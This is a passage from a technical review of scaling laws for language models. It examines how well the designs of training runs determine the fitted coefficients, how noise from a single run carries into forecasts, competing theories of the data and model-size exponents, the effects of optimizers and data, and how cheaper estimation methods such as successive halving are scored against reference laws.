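Kricheli and colleagues also checked how often published laws were fitted to training runs with too little variety. Of 206 papers, they found 24 that fitted a formula in both N and D and gave enough detail to recover the ratios. They set the limit for the condition number at 100, which lets the worst-determined combination of A and B be up to ten times as uncertain as the best. Eleven designs passed and 13 failed, including three that used only one ratio.

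The failures include the OLMo ladder, a series of small models that Bhagia and colleagues trained to forecast larger ones. They also include DataDecide, a suite by Magnusson and colleagues for comparing training texts, and a study by Hu and colleagues that recommends 192 tokens per parameter. The table lists them alongside designs whose laws were discussed earlier.

| Design | Tokens per parameter | Condition number for A and B |
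|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (Farseer) | 0.3 to 2,570 | 12 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.04 to 341 | 18 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.03 to 56,000 | 48 |
| OLMo ladder | 20, 40, 100 and 200 | 210 |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 to 60 | 330 |
| Volkova and colleagues | 30, 50, 100 and 200 | 380 |
| DataDecide | 100 | infinite |

Kaplan's runs pass the test, but that doesn't explain why the study's advice differs from Chinchilla's, because the advice came from the compute-efficient frontier, not the fit in N and D. Hu's recommendation is doubtful because it lies far outside the ratios in the runs. Still, a prediction can fail the test and be accurate. Bhagia and colleagues used their ladder to forecast two models trained at 385 and 571 tokens per parameter, also outside the range of their runs, and missed their losses on benchmark tasks by only about 5 to 7 percent. DataDecide used a single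 ratio, and a five-value formula in N and D missed its targets by 231 percent on average, while a simpler law in compute alone missed them by 6.5 percent.

The count of 13 failures depends on the limit on the condition number. Nine of the ten failed designs with more than one ratio have condition numbers between 120 and 380, so several would pass under a slightly higher limit. The count also depends on the data exponent used in the test. Kricheli and colleagues used the exponent each paper reported, but with 0.28 for every design, only ten would have failed.

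Passing the test also guarantees less than it seems to, because the test treats the exponents as known. When the exponents have to be fitted too, a change in A can offset a change in α, even if the ratios vary enough to separate A from B. Hoffmann's runs pass easily, yet very different fits match them almost as well as the best one.

### Avoiding the split altogether

Another response is to stop estimating the contributions of N and D separately. Kricheli and colleagues point to two such alternatives from *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). That paper predicts how often a model solves mathematics problems when it has k attempts at each, so its results concern success rates instead of next-token loss. It uses eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at several stages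 of training.

One alternative is a law in compute alone. The team proves that such a law is the envelope of the law in N and D, meaning the best result at each budget when every run uses the optimal split. It has only three fitted values, but it doesn't show how to split a budget, and a run with a poor split will do worse than the law predicts.

The other law relates a model's success rate to the probability it gives to gold references, which are worked solutions that come with the benchmark. Its fitted values stayed stable even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. For the laws in compute and in N and D, the values settled only when the fit included models within a factor of about 30 to 300 of the target's compute.

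This stability did not improve the forecasts, since all three laws predicted the most expensive model about equally well. The gold-reference law also requires the probability that the large model will give to the solutions, which nobody knows before training it. To plan a training run with this law, a developer would first have to forecast that probability with another one.

### How one bad run moves a forecast

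Even a well-designed set of runs contains errors. A loss can be too high because nobody found the best learning rate, or a little off in either direction because of the random starting parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) analyses how such errors carry over into a forecast. If the floor is known, fitting a power law amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithms of L − E. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measured points, and ordinary least squares gives run j the weight

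w_j = 1/n + (x_j − x̄)·(x* − x̄)/Σ(x_i − x̄)²

where n is the number of runs, x is the logarithm of compute, x̄ is its average over the runs and x* is its value at the target.

For five runs with budgets ten times apart and a target 100 times beyond the largest, the weights from the smallest run to the largest are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. An error of 1 percent in the largest run moves the forecast by 1 percent in the same direction, while the same error in the smallest run moves it by 0.6 percent in the opposite direction. If the smallest model is badly tuned and its loss is too high, the fitted line is too steep and the predicted loss for the large model is too low. With only three budgets and the same distance to the target, the weights are −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83, so the line magnifies errors in both the smallest and largest runs.

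These percentages are shares of the part of the loss above the floor, so small errors matter more than they look. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, an error of 0.008 at 10^21 FLOPs is about 0.3 percent of the total loss but 1.6 percent of the part above the floor.

An error of that size is realistic. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.008 across five runs of a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens of text, when both the starting parameters and the order of the text varied. Varying only one of the two gave almost the same spread. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), five runs of a model with 50 million parameters and 6 billion tokens had a standard deviation of 0.0027. That figure leaves out the separate error from measuring the loss on a limited sample of held-out text.

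### What 485 published models show

Small repeated experiments like these probably understate the variation between models in practice. Choshen and colleagues collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and used them to fit over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they fitted the three-term formula to various selections of the smaller models and measured how well it predicted the losses of the largest ones.

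The best predictions were typically off by about 4 percent, close to the largest differences reported between repeated runs of one model. The laws were still much more accurate than assuming that the large model would only match the best smaller one, which gave an average error of 18 percent.

Choshen and colleagues found that models closer in size to the target were usually more informative, but the benefit was neither strong nor steady, and adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse. In the Pythia family, a model with 2.8 billion parameters deviated from the trend, and laws that included it could make large errors in predicting the target. Cross-validation, which leaves out one model at a time and predicts it from the rest, did not identify the problem. A researcher who sees only the final losses may therefore be unable to reliably tell an unlucky run from a real bend in the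 curve.

Fitting a scaling law to more models reduces the effect of a bad one. Choshen and colleagues suggest using at least five, and prefer new sizes to repeated runs of the same size, because each new size adds information about scale while also averaging out chance. For the same compute, fits to many small models sometimes predicted better than fits to a few large ones. This advice conflicts somewhat with the earlier point about compute range, because a law fitted to small models has to extrapolate further. Whether noise or extrapolation is the worse problem depends on how noisy the runs are and how far away the target is.

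Choshen and colleagues' clearest practical finding is that including intermediate checkpoints, the saved states of a model partway through training, improved predictions considerably compared with using only the end of training. Hoffmann and colleagues had argued against using losses from partway through long schedules.

Part of the reason is probably that checkpoints supply losses at many values of D for every model size. All the main Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so B/D^β is the same for each of their final losses, and a fit to final losses alone cannot separate it from E. Checkpoints require no extra training, but successive checkpoints from one run share the same random variation, so a thousand of them are much less informative than a thousand separate runs.

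Including very early checkpoints increased the error. The loss often jumps or rises in that phase, and the formula does not describe it well. For some families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT models, dropping checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from above 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent. Dropping less gave noisier results, and dropping more made little difference.

A developer can also train the large model itself for part of its planned run and extrapolate from there. Model size is then constant, so the developer only has to predict the data term. Choshen and colleagues found that this can work well but may take up to 30 percent of the full training run.

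They also looked for patterns in the fitted values across families and found that three combinations of the five values explained 99.5 percent of the variation. The logarithm of each coefficient rose almost linearly with its exponent. They suggest that scaling laws may need fewer than five free values. But the fitting process alone could produce this pattern, because A and α can offset each other. T5-Pile, whose architecture has separate parts for reading and writing text, did not follow the pattern, and four families that had trained repeatedly on the same text had a different relationship between B and β.

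## Do the training data and the model family change the law itself?

Better searches and better-chosen runs would remove some of the disagreement between published laws. The rest may exist because models with different training text or architectures follow different laws. Choshen and colleagues found large differences between model families in all five fitted values. But families usually differ in text, architecture and training settings at once, so those fits don't show which of these matters.

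The effect of better training text also depends on which fitted values it changes. If it lowers only the coefficient B, each new token is worth a fixed number of old tokens at every scale, and a developer can measure that number with small runs. If it changes the exponent, the advantage grows or shrinks with scale, so small runs can give misleading estimates. The exponent also determines how much text further progress takes. Halving the data term takes 8 times as much text if the data exponent is one third, and about 140 times as much if it is 0.14. Researchers have derived values near both from theory, and which is right is still disputed.

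### Exponents from the statistics of text

In 2024, DeepSeek attributed its high model-size exponent to the quality of its training text. Porian and colleagues found a lower exponent on the same text, so text quality was probably not the whole explanation.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how much extra context helps. Let H_n be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for a perfect predictor who sees the previous n tokens. It falls towards a floor H_∞, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as n^−γ. The second property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the data exponent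 of the three-term formula, which the paper calls α_D.)

A collection of D tokens gives only a noisy estimate of any correlation, with an error proportional to 1/√D. A correlation at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^−β is larger than that, which means that n must be below about D^(1/(2β)). A model trained on D tokens can therefore use context only up to roughly this distance. Putting the distance into the formula for uncertainty gives

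L − H_∞ ∝ [D^(1/(2β))]^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β)

The team tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest amounts of text | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
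| Measured, 12 and 8 smallest amounts | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is impressive for a formula with no free parameters. But measuring γ required models as well as text. There are far too many possible contexts to count, so the team trained transformers and used their loss at each context length as an estimate of H_n. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The WikiText value is based on only three points.

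The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks, so even in their theory an unsuitable architecture can lower the exponent. For a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the losses at different context lengths lined up best when β was about 0.65, rather than the measured 0.88. With that value, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still agreed with 0.185.

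A bigger difficulty is that the theory describes only the loss above an irreducible floor, while the team fitted straight lines to the whole loss on logarithmic axes. This makes the exponent look smaller than it is. If half of the loss were irreducible, an apparent exponent of 0.17 would mean a true one of 0.34. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that leaving out the floor nearly halved the model-size exponent for six Pythia models.

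Other theories also derive the exponent from the data, but use different statistics. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as collecting patterns, where the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^−a. A sample of size D probably contains the patterns down to rank D^(1/a), and the total frequency of the rarer ones is proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). The exponent is one third when a = 1.5 and one sixth when a = 1.2. If learning a pattern takes several examples of it, only the coefficient changes. *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for kernel regression, a simpler method whose behaviour theorists can calculate. There the exponent depends on how redundant the data are, and the most redundant source in a mixture determines it.

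### Power laws from random graphs

These theories trace the power law in the loss back to a power law in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. The team trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in random walks, which move between the nodes of a network along randomly chosen links. The network itself was connected at random, so neither it nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still followed a power law, which fitted with about a seventh of the squared error of an exponential curve as model size grew, and about a twenty-fourth as the amount of data grew.

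The exponents were not the same for all data, however. The team also trained on sequences that came progressively closer to real text:

| Training sequences | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walks on about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Text generated from the frequencies of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
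| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Across the last four rows, the data exponent changes little, while the model-size exponent falls by half. The training text therefore seems to affect the model-size exponent more than the data exponent, at least for small transformers that process only 50 tokens at a time.

The random walks also show that the data exponent depends on the learner. Counting how often each node follows another would give an error proportional to 1/D, which is a data exponent of 1. The transformers learned the same walks with an exponent of about 0.7.

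### The case for fixed exponents

In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (June 2026), Liu and Gore argue that current language models all share the same exponents, and that the training text and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients. They cite the random-graph study as part of the basis for this view, although its exponents vary with the data.

Their argument has three parts. The first concerns softmax, the last step in a language model, which converts scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. To become nearly certain of one token, the model has to move the scores further and further apart. If s is the scale of the scores, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/s, because only cases close to a tie between tokens are still uncertain. The gradient, which drives s upwards, is the slope of that loss and is proportional to 1/s². Hence

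ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3)

Time here means the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If every step uses new text and the batch size and learning rate are constant, time is proportional to D, which gives a data exponent of one third.

The other two parts concern width and depth. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other, and Liu and Gore put the resulting loss at 1/m for a model of width m. Many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ for ℓ layers. Together this gives

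L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed parameter count N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so the last two terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3). This gives the three-term formula with α = β = 1/3. As compute grows, parameters and tokens should grow in the constant ratio D/N = (c_D/c_N)³.

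The ratio of a model's width to its number of layers has little effect on loss near the optimum. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio is about 64, and that any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the part of the loss above the floor by less than 5 percent.

They fitted the formula to three sets of runs with the exponents fixed, and then checked what exponents the data would choose:

| Runs | Left out of the fit | Exponents when free to vary |
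|---|---|---|
| Pythia, eight models | the first one or two checkpoints of each model, and the two smallest models when fitting width and depth | time 0.31 to 0.37, in four models |
| Chinchilla, 245 runs | the 10 with the least text | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 404 runs | the 80 with the highest loss | model size 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The theory applies only to large, well-trained models, so leaving some runs out makes sense. But Liu and Gore chose how many Chinchilla and Farseer runs to drop by minimizing the standard errors of the coefficients, with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values. This rule favours dropping runs that the formula fits badly. When the exponents were left free, they were fitted to the same reduced sets, so they are not an independent check. Even then, the Farseer model-size exponent is about three standard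 errors below one third.

The coefficients vary more. The best number of tokens per parameter is 60 ± 38 for Pythia, 36 ± 2 for Chinchilla and 21 ± 0.5 for Farseer. Calculating this number involves cubing the ratio of the coefficients, which magnifies small errors, and the quoted uncertainties don't include all of the resulting error. When Liu and Gore fitted the Chinchilla runs with a single size term instead of separate terms for width and depth, their coefficients implied about 24 tokens per parameter.

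### Can the runs decide between the two views?

The Chinchilla runs do not provide enough evidence to distinguish exponents of one third from the fitted ones. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, both exponents are within two standard errors of one third. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the refit and the Liu–Gore law with a single size term both predict a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, the refit predicts 1.97 and the Liu–Gore law predicts 1.95. At Gopher's compute budget, the optimal model size is 72 billion parameters under the refit and about 63 billion under the Liu–Gore law.

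If the three-term formula is right, a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19 does not fit these runs. This doesn't refute Cagnetta and colleagues, because they measured γ and β only for TinyStories and WikiText and so made no prediction for Chinchilla's training text.

The two theories also describe different experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues study what a model can learn from a limited collection of text when compute is plentiful. Liu and Gore study a model trained on a steady supply of new text, and argue that the real limit is the number of training steps. D is the number of tokens in both, but its exponent could be 0.15 in one and 0.33 in the other without contradiction.

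Liu and Gore themselves suggest that each theory may hold at a different stage. Early in training, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, its predictions become sharply peaked, and the exponent steepens to one third. The TinyStories results don't show this steepening. The measured exponent falls from about 0.19 to about 0.16 as the fit includes larger amounts of text. But leaving out the floor or the models' limited context could hide a steepening.

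Both theories may also be too simple. *Skaling* and the Farseer team found that the benefit of extra text depends on model size, a dependence that the Liu–Gore formula treats as a small correction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted a separate data curve to each Chinchilla model size and got exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. These curves matched the runs much better than the three-term formula, though they had many more adjustable values.

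A direct test would train the same models on several text datasets with clearly different values of γ/(2β) and estimate a loss floor for each. TinyStories and WikiText are too alike for this, because their predicted exponents differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.028. The slopes measured on eight points do differ, at 0.173 to 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.147 to 0.161 for WikiText. But a single exponent would produce both sets of slopes if the share of the loss above the floor were about a seventh smaller on WikiText.

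### Changing only the optimizer

Optimizers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can change the optimizer and keep the text and architecture the same. Volkova and colleagues compared five optimizers on OLMo-style models trained on ClimbMix, a text collection, and on Llama-style models trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. For the OLMo-style models, fitting each optimizer separately gave model-size exponents from 0.34 to 0.49 and data exponents from 0.24 to 0.38. The runs determine these exponents poorly, so the team preferred its law that uses AdamW's exponents for every optimizer and gives each one its own multipliers for N and D.

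The multiplier for N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so the optimizer hardly changed the value of a parameter. The multiplier for D shows how many AdamW tokens each token is worth:

| Optimizer | OLMo-style models on ClimbMix | Llama-style models on FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

These results fit the idea that the optimizer changes a coefficient and not an exponent, but they don't prove it, because the team imposed the shared exponents. On the OLMo-style runs, the shared law had at least 15 times the error of the separate fits. But when the team fitted only models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shared law had less than half the error of the separate fits. Fewer adjustable values gave better forecasts, which can happen even if the exponents differ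 slightly. The text and the architecture both changed between the two columns, so it is unclear which made the newer optimizers more valuable on ClimbMix.

In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a toy model with a single softmax layer. Part of its loss comes from weights that are still too small, and the rest from weights that point in the wrong direction. With plain gradient descent, both parts fall with an exponent of about one third. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, the first part falls with an exponent of 0.48 and the second with an exponent of 0.08, so the total follows no single power law during a run.

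A higher learning rate reduces the first part and increases the second. When the team retuned the learning rate for each amount of data D, the best loss fell as D^−0.341 for both optimizers. They also found that 2r + u was close to 1 for all seven optimizers they tried, where r and u are the exponents of the two parts. In their theory, the tuned data exponent is (2r + u)/3, or about one third.

This supports Liu and Gore on the exponent for tuned runs but weakens their evidence from Pythia, which comes from the learning curves of single runs with an Adam-type optimizer. The toy model shows no fixed exponent for such curves. It also only partly matches real language models, since its best learning rate for Adam fell as D^−0.25, while studies of language models report about D^−0.32.

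Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found the opposite for the model-size exponent. They compared five optimizer variants on random-feature regression, a standard simplified model of scaling. Optimizers that rescale the gradient, as Adam does, consistently gave steeper laws. Lee and colleagues measured the data exponent, so the two studies don't contradict each other. It is not yet known whether these optimizers also give steeper laws for large language models.

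### Damaging the data on purpose

Two collections of text differ in many respects at once, so Han, Saria and colleagues (*Meta-Scaling Laws*, 2026) altered individual collections in controlled ways. Some changes were reversible, such as multiplying the inputs by a random invertible matrix. Others destroyed information, such as merging similar tokens. For each version, they trained four to six model sizes on five or six amounts of data.

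Reversible changes left the scaling curves nearly the same, for text as well as for images and speech. A reversible change keeps all the information about the answer, so the best possible loss stays the same. When the changes destroyed information, the curves flattened and levelled off at a higher loss. The clearest numbers come from a different task, predicting deaths in hospital from patients' vital signs with added noise:

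| Information kept | Data exponent, fitted | Data exponent, predicted | Floor, fitted | Floor, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.284 | 0.296 | 2.65 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 0.244 | 0.251 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 25% | 0.193 | 0.182 | 5.14 | 4.78 |

The fitted exponent falls by about a third from the top row to the bottom, which is evidence against fully fixed exponents. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the task is different and the floor changes along with the exponent.

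The predictions are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues report errors within 3 percent for the exponent, but the errors in the table reach 5.5 percent. They use the formula

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

where ρ is the share of information kept and ν, κ and μ are fitted constants. For any one value of ρ, this is the three-term formula with a larger coefficient, a higher floor and the same exponent β. The formula therefore cannot explain the falling exponents in the table, and something else in the fitting procedure must produce them.

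### A different test text

In most of these experiments, the test text changes along with the training text. Cagnetta and colleagues tested their TinyStories models on TinyStories and their WikiText models on WikiText. A different exponent could therefore mean that the models learned differently, or only that the new test was harder. Pythia is an exception. Its models trained on the Pile, but Liu and Gore measured their loss on a different dataset, FineWeb.

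A short calculation shows why a law for one test text need not hold for another. Suppose the three-term formula describes the loss L₁ on one text exactly, and that the loss L₂ on a second text follows L₁ through a power law:

L₂ − E₂ = K·(L₁ − E₁)^k, so L₂ = E₂ + K·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Skaling formula, so the three-term formula is wrong for the second text unless k = 1. The best split stays the same, but the exponent for compute along that split is also multiplied by k. A developer might therefore be able to reuse the recommended model size from one test text but not the predicted loss.

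If a test set is half web text and half code, its loss is the average of two curves. Suppose the two losses, measured above their floors, start out equal and fall with exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 as the training data grows. The combined exponent starts at 0.40, then drops to 0.36 after a hundredfold increase in data and to 0.33 after another hundredfold increase. A different ratio of web text to code would give a different fitted exponent for the same models.

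*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied what determines the relation between losses on different texts and on benchmark tasks. The training data had the largest influence. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer generally mattered little, as did the choice between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a very different architecture. The conversion from one loss to another may therefore work for many models trained on the same text, but fail when the text changes. Two models with the same loss on held-out web pages can perform differently on a benchmark if they trained on different text. The result doesn't show whether the training text changes the exponents for N and D, because it concerns only the relation between losses.

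## How can a cheaper method be tested when the true law is unknown?

Anyone who proposes a cheaper way to estimate a scaling law has to compare its estimates with a reference, and the choice of reference can change how accurate the method appears. For example, Schram and colleagues scored the same estimates against two reference laws and published both sets of results.

### Stopping unpromising models early

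Schram and colleagues want to estimate the compute-efficient frontier of a set of models between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs. They describe it with a power law that has no irreducible loss, L = (C/a)^(−γ). Ideally, they would divide their compute budget so that the fitted law came as close as possible to the correct one, but that requires knowing the correct law, which would mean training every model to the end. They therefore give their algorithm the easier task of finding the model that reaches the lowest loss within the budget, and then fit the law to the learning curves from that search.

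The algorithm, Successive Halving, comes from research on tuning training settings. It trains every model briefly, keeps the half with the lowest losses, trains those for longer, and repeats. Every round gets an equal share of the budget, so each surviving model receives more compute than before. With 20 models and a budget of 10^4 petaFLOPs, each of the five rounds gets 2,000 petaFLOPs. (A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations, so the whole budget is 10^19 FLOPs.)

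| Round | Models | PetaFLOPs per model in this round | FLOPs per surviving model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| 3 | 5 | 400 | 7.0 × 10^17 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 3.7 × 10^18 |

Plain halving favours small models. They reach a moderate loss quickly and then level off, so the method may drop a large model before its advantage shows. The second version tries to correct this by predicting how each model's loss curve will continue. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole curves and updates them as measurements arrive. It treats the curves as correlated, so a small model that has already levelled off helps predict when a larger one will. The algorithm then keeps the models with the lowest predicted loss at the end of the search, whatever their current loss.

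### Two references and the area between curves

For the test, the team trained 90 models with nanoGPT, a compact open implementation of GPT. The models had 8 to 48 layers and up to 1.5 billion parameters, and trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In each trial, the team drew 5, 10 or 20 models at random and gave the algorithm only as much of each recorded curve as its budget allowed. They ran 100 trials per setting.

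The first reference is a power law the team fitted to all 90 curves. For the second, they used the complete curves of only the models drawn in the trial, so it changes from trial to trial. The distance between an estimate and a reference is the area between their two lines from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs.

Schram and colleagues illustrate this measure with a picture but give no formula. They don't state the base of the logarithms, which quantities are on logarithmic axes when the area is computed, or whether they divide the area by the width of the range. The picture also shades a much wider range, from 10^13 to 10^23 FLOPs. These details change what a score means. For example, with natural logarithms on both axes, the range is 4.6 units wide, and an area of 0.09 corresponds to an average gap of about 2 percent in the loss. With base-10 logarithms, the range is 2 units wide, and the same area corresponds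 to about 11 percent.

Even with a full definition, very different errors can produce the same area. Suppose the logarithms are natural and the area is 0.1. The estimate could have the right exponent but give losses that are 2.2 percent too high everywhere. It could also cross the reference at 10^19 FLOPs with an exponent that is wrong by 0.019, about a third of the typical exponent for these models. At 10^23 FLOPs, the first error would still be 2.2 percent, but the second would have grown to 19 percent.

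### What the scores show

The table gives the average area for each setting. "Halving" is the plain version and "predictive" the one with the Gaussian process.

| Models | Budget in petaFLOPs | Halving, all 90 curves | Predictive, all 90 curves | Halving, drawn models | Predictive, drawn models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^4 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.08 |
| 5 | 10^5 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.07 |
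| 10 | 10^4 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| 10 | 10^5 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.05 |
| 20 | 10^4 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.08 |
| 20 | 10^5 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

With 20 models, the better method depends on which law is used as the reference. At the smaller budget, the predictive version is slightly closer to the law from all 90 curves, and plain halving is closer to the law from the drawn models. At the larger budget, the order reverses for both references.

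All these differences are well within the spread, so a researcher who used either method once could not expect to notice them. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the 100 trials, the averages are much more precise. Plain halving's lead of 0.03 at the smaller budget would then be roughly three standard errors, and the predictive version's lead of 0.01 would be about one.

In all six settings, the predictive version was better at the easier task of finding a low-loss model. Its lowest loss was closer than plain halving's to the lowest that the drawn models reached when fully trained. With 20 models and the smaller budget, the gap was 0.59, against 0.67 for plain halving. Yet plain halving came closer to the law from those same models, so finding a better model does not guarantee a better law.

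A larger budget did not always help either. With five models, ten times as much compute worsened plain halving's result from 0.09 to 0.19, measured against the law from all 90 curves. This comparison probably does not isolate the effect of the budget, because the average compute needed to fully train the five models also rose, from 1.9 × 10^5 to 4.1 × 10^5 petaFLOPs. The larger budget seems to have come with larger models, and the team shows in an appendix that a different set of models can change the law by itself.

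The smaller budget also covers little of the range the law is supposed to describe. It totals 10^19 FLOPs, so no single curve can reach the part between 10^19 and 10^20. With 20 models, only two curves get past 10^18, and the longest stops at 3.7 × 10^18. Most of the line is therefore extrapolated from a few curves, and it may be close to the references as much because the frontier is straight over this range as because of which models were chosen.

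The 98.7 percent saving comes from this setting. Fully training the 20 models would take 7.7 × 10^5 petaFLOPs on average, and the budget was 10^4, or 1.3 percent of that. Any method that spent 10^4 petaFLOPs would save as much, so the important comparison is how good a law each method gets with that compute. Schram and colleagues compared halving with an equal split of the budget only on the lowest loss, where the equal split was about 11 percent worse in this setting. They did not report an area for the equal split. It would have stopped every curve at 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, below the range of interest, so it would probably have done badly here. With the larger budget, all 20 curves would have reached 5 × 10^18 FLOPs, and the outcome is harder to guess.

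### Four kinds of reference

Schram and colleagues also use a third kind of reference, a law built into simulated runs. Other teams use a fourth, the measured losses of expensive runs that they left out of the fit.

| Reference | What a close match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Law fitted to the whole pool of runs | The cheaper method reproduces the full fit | Whether the full fit is right |
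| Law fitted to the selected models, fully trained | Stopping early did little harm | Whether those models represent the family |
| Law built into simulated runs | The method can recover a law of that form | Whether real models follow such a law |
| Measured losses of held-out expensive runs | The forecast was right for those runs | Other recipes, other splits of compute, and larger scales |

The first two share a weakness, because the estimate and the reference use some of the same runs. A mistake in those runs affects both, so comparing them largely fails to reveal it. For example, all the nanoGPT curves follow a learning-rate schedule planned for 10 billion tokens, so the losses measured partway through are too high, as they were in Kaplan's study. The 10-billion-token limit also leaves the largest model with fewer than seven tokens per parameter. Schram and colleagues say that their frontier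 is the best for this fixed amount of text and differs from Chinchilla's.

Both references and both estimates also assume the same formula, a power law without an irreducible loss, so comparing them cannot show whether leaving out that term was a mistake. Zhao and Ren measured how much leaving it out can matter for the Pythia models. They fitted a power law without the term to the smaller models, and it predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Adding the term cut the average error on the held-out models from 22 to 6 percent for one version of Pythia, and from 22 to 10 percent for another.

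### Predicting curves that nobody trained

An earlier method by the same team depends even more on a reference from the whole pool. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) predicted entire learning curves for models that were not in the method's training data. They used 30 nanoGPT models in a grid of five widths and six depths. Their Gaussian process learns how the curves change with width and depth, then predicts the curves missing from the grid. The team then fitted a power law to the measured and predicted curves together.

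| Curves available to the method | Share of the full cost | Fitted exponent | Area from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partial grid | 21% | 0.043 ± 0.002 | 0.521 ± 0.069 |
| Second partial grid | 34% | 0.052 ± 0.005 | 0.160 ± 0.172 |
| All but the five largest models | 85% | 0.059 ± 0.006 | 0.111 ± 0.222 |

The reference is a power law fitted to all 30 measured curves, with an exponent of 0.056. In the last row, the method was given 25 of those 30 curves, so much of its agreement with the reference comes from shared data. The other five curves take the most compute to measure, but predicting them saved only 15 percent of the total. The average area shrinks as the method gets more curves, but the spread grows to twice the average, which suggests that a few of the ten repetitions gave very poor predictions.

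The definition of the area is unclear. The printed coefficients give realistic losses only if the logarithms are natural. With natural logarithms, the area between the printed lines for the first partial grid, from 10^13 to 10^23 FLOPs, is about 1.7. In base-10 logarithms, it is about 0.33. The reported value, 0.521, matches neither. The mismatch could arise because the reported value is an average over ten fits, which need not equal the area for the average line. These scores also cannot be compared with those of the halving study, because they cover ten orders of magnitude of compute instead of two.

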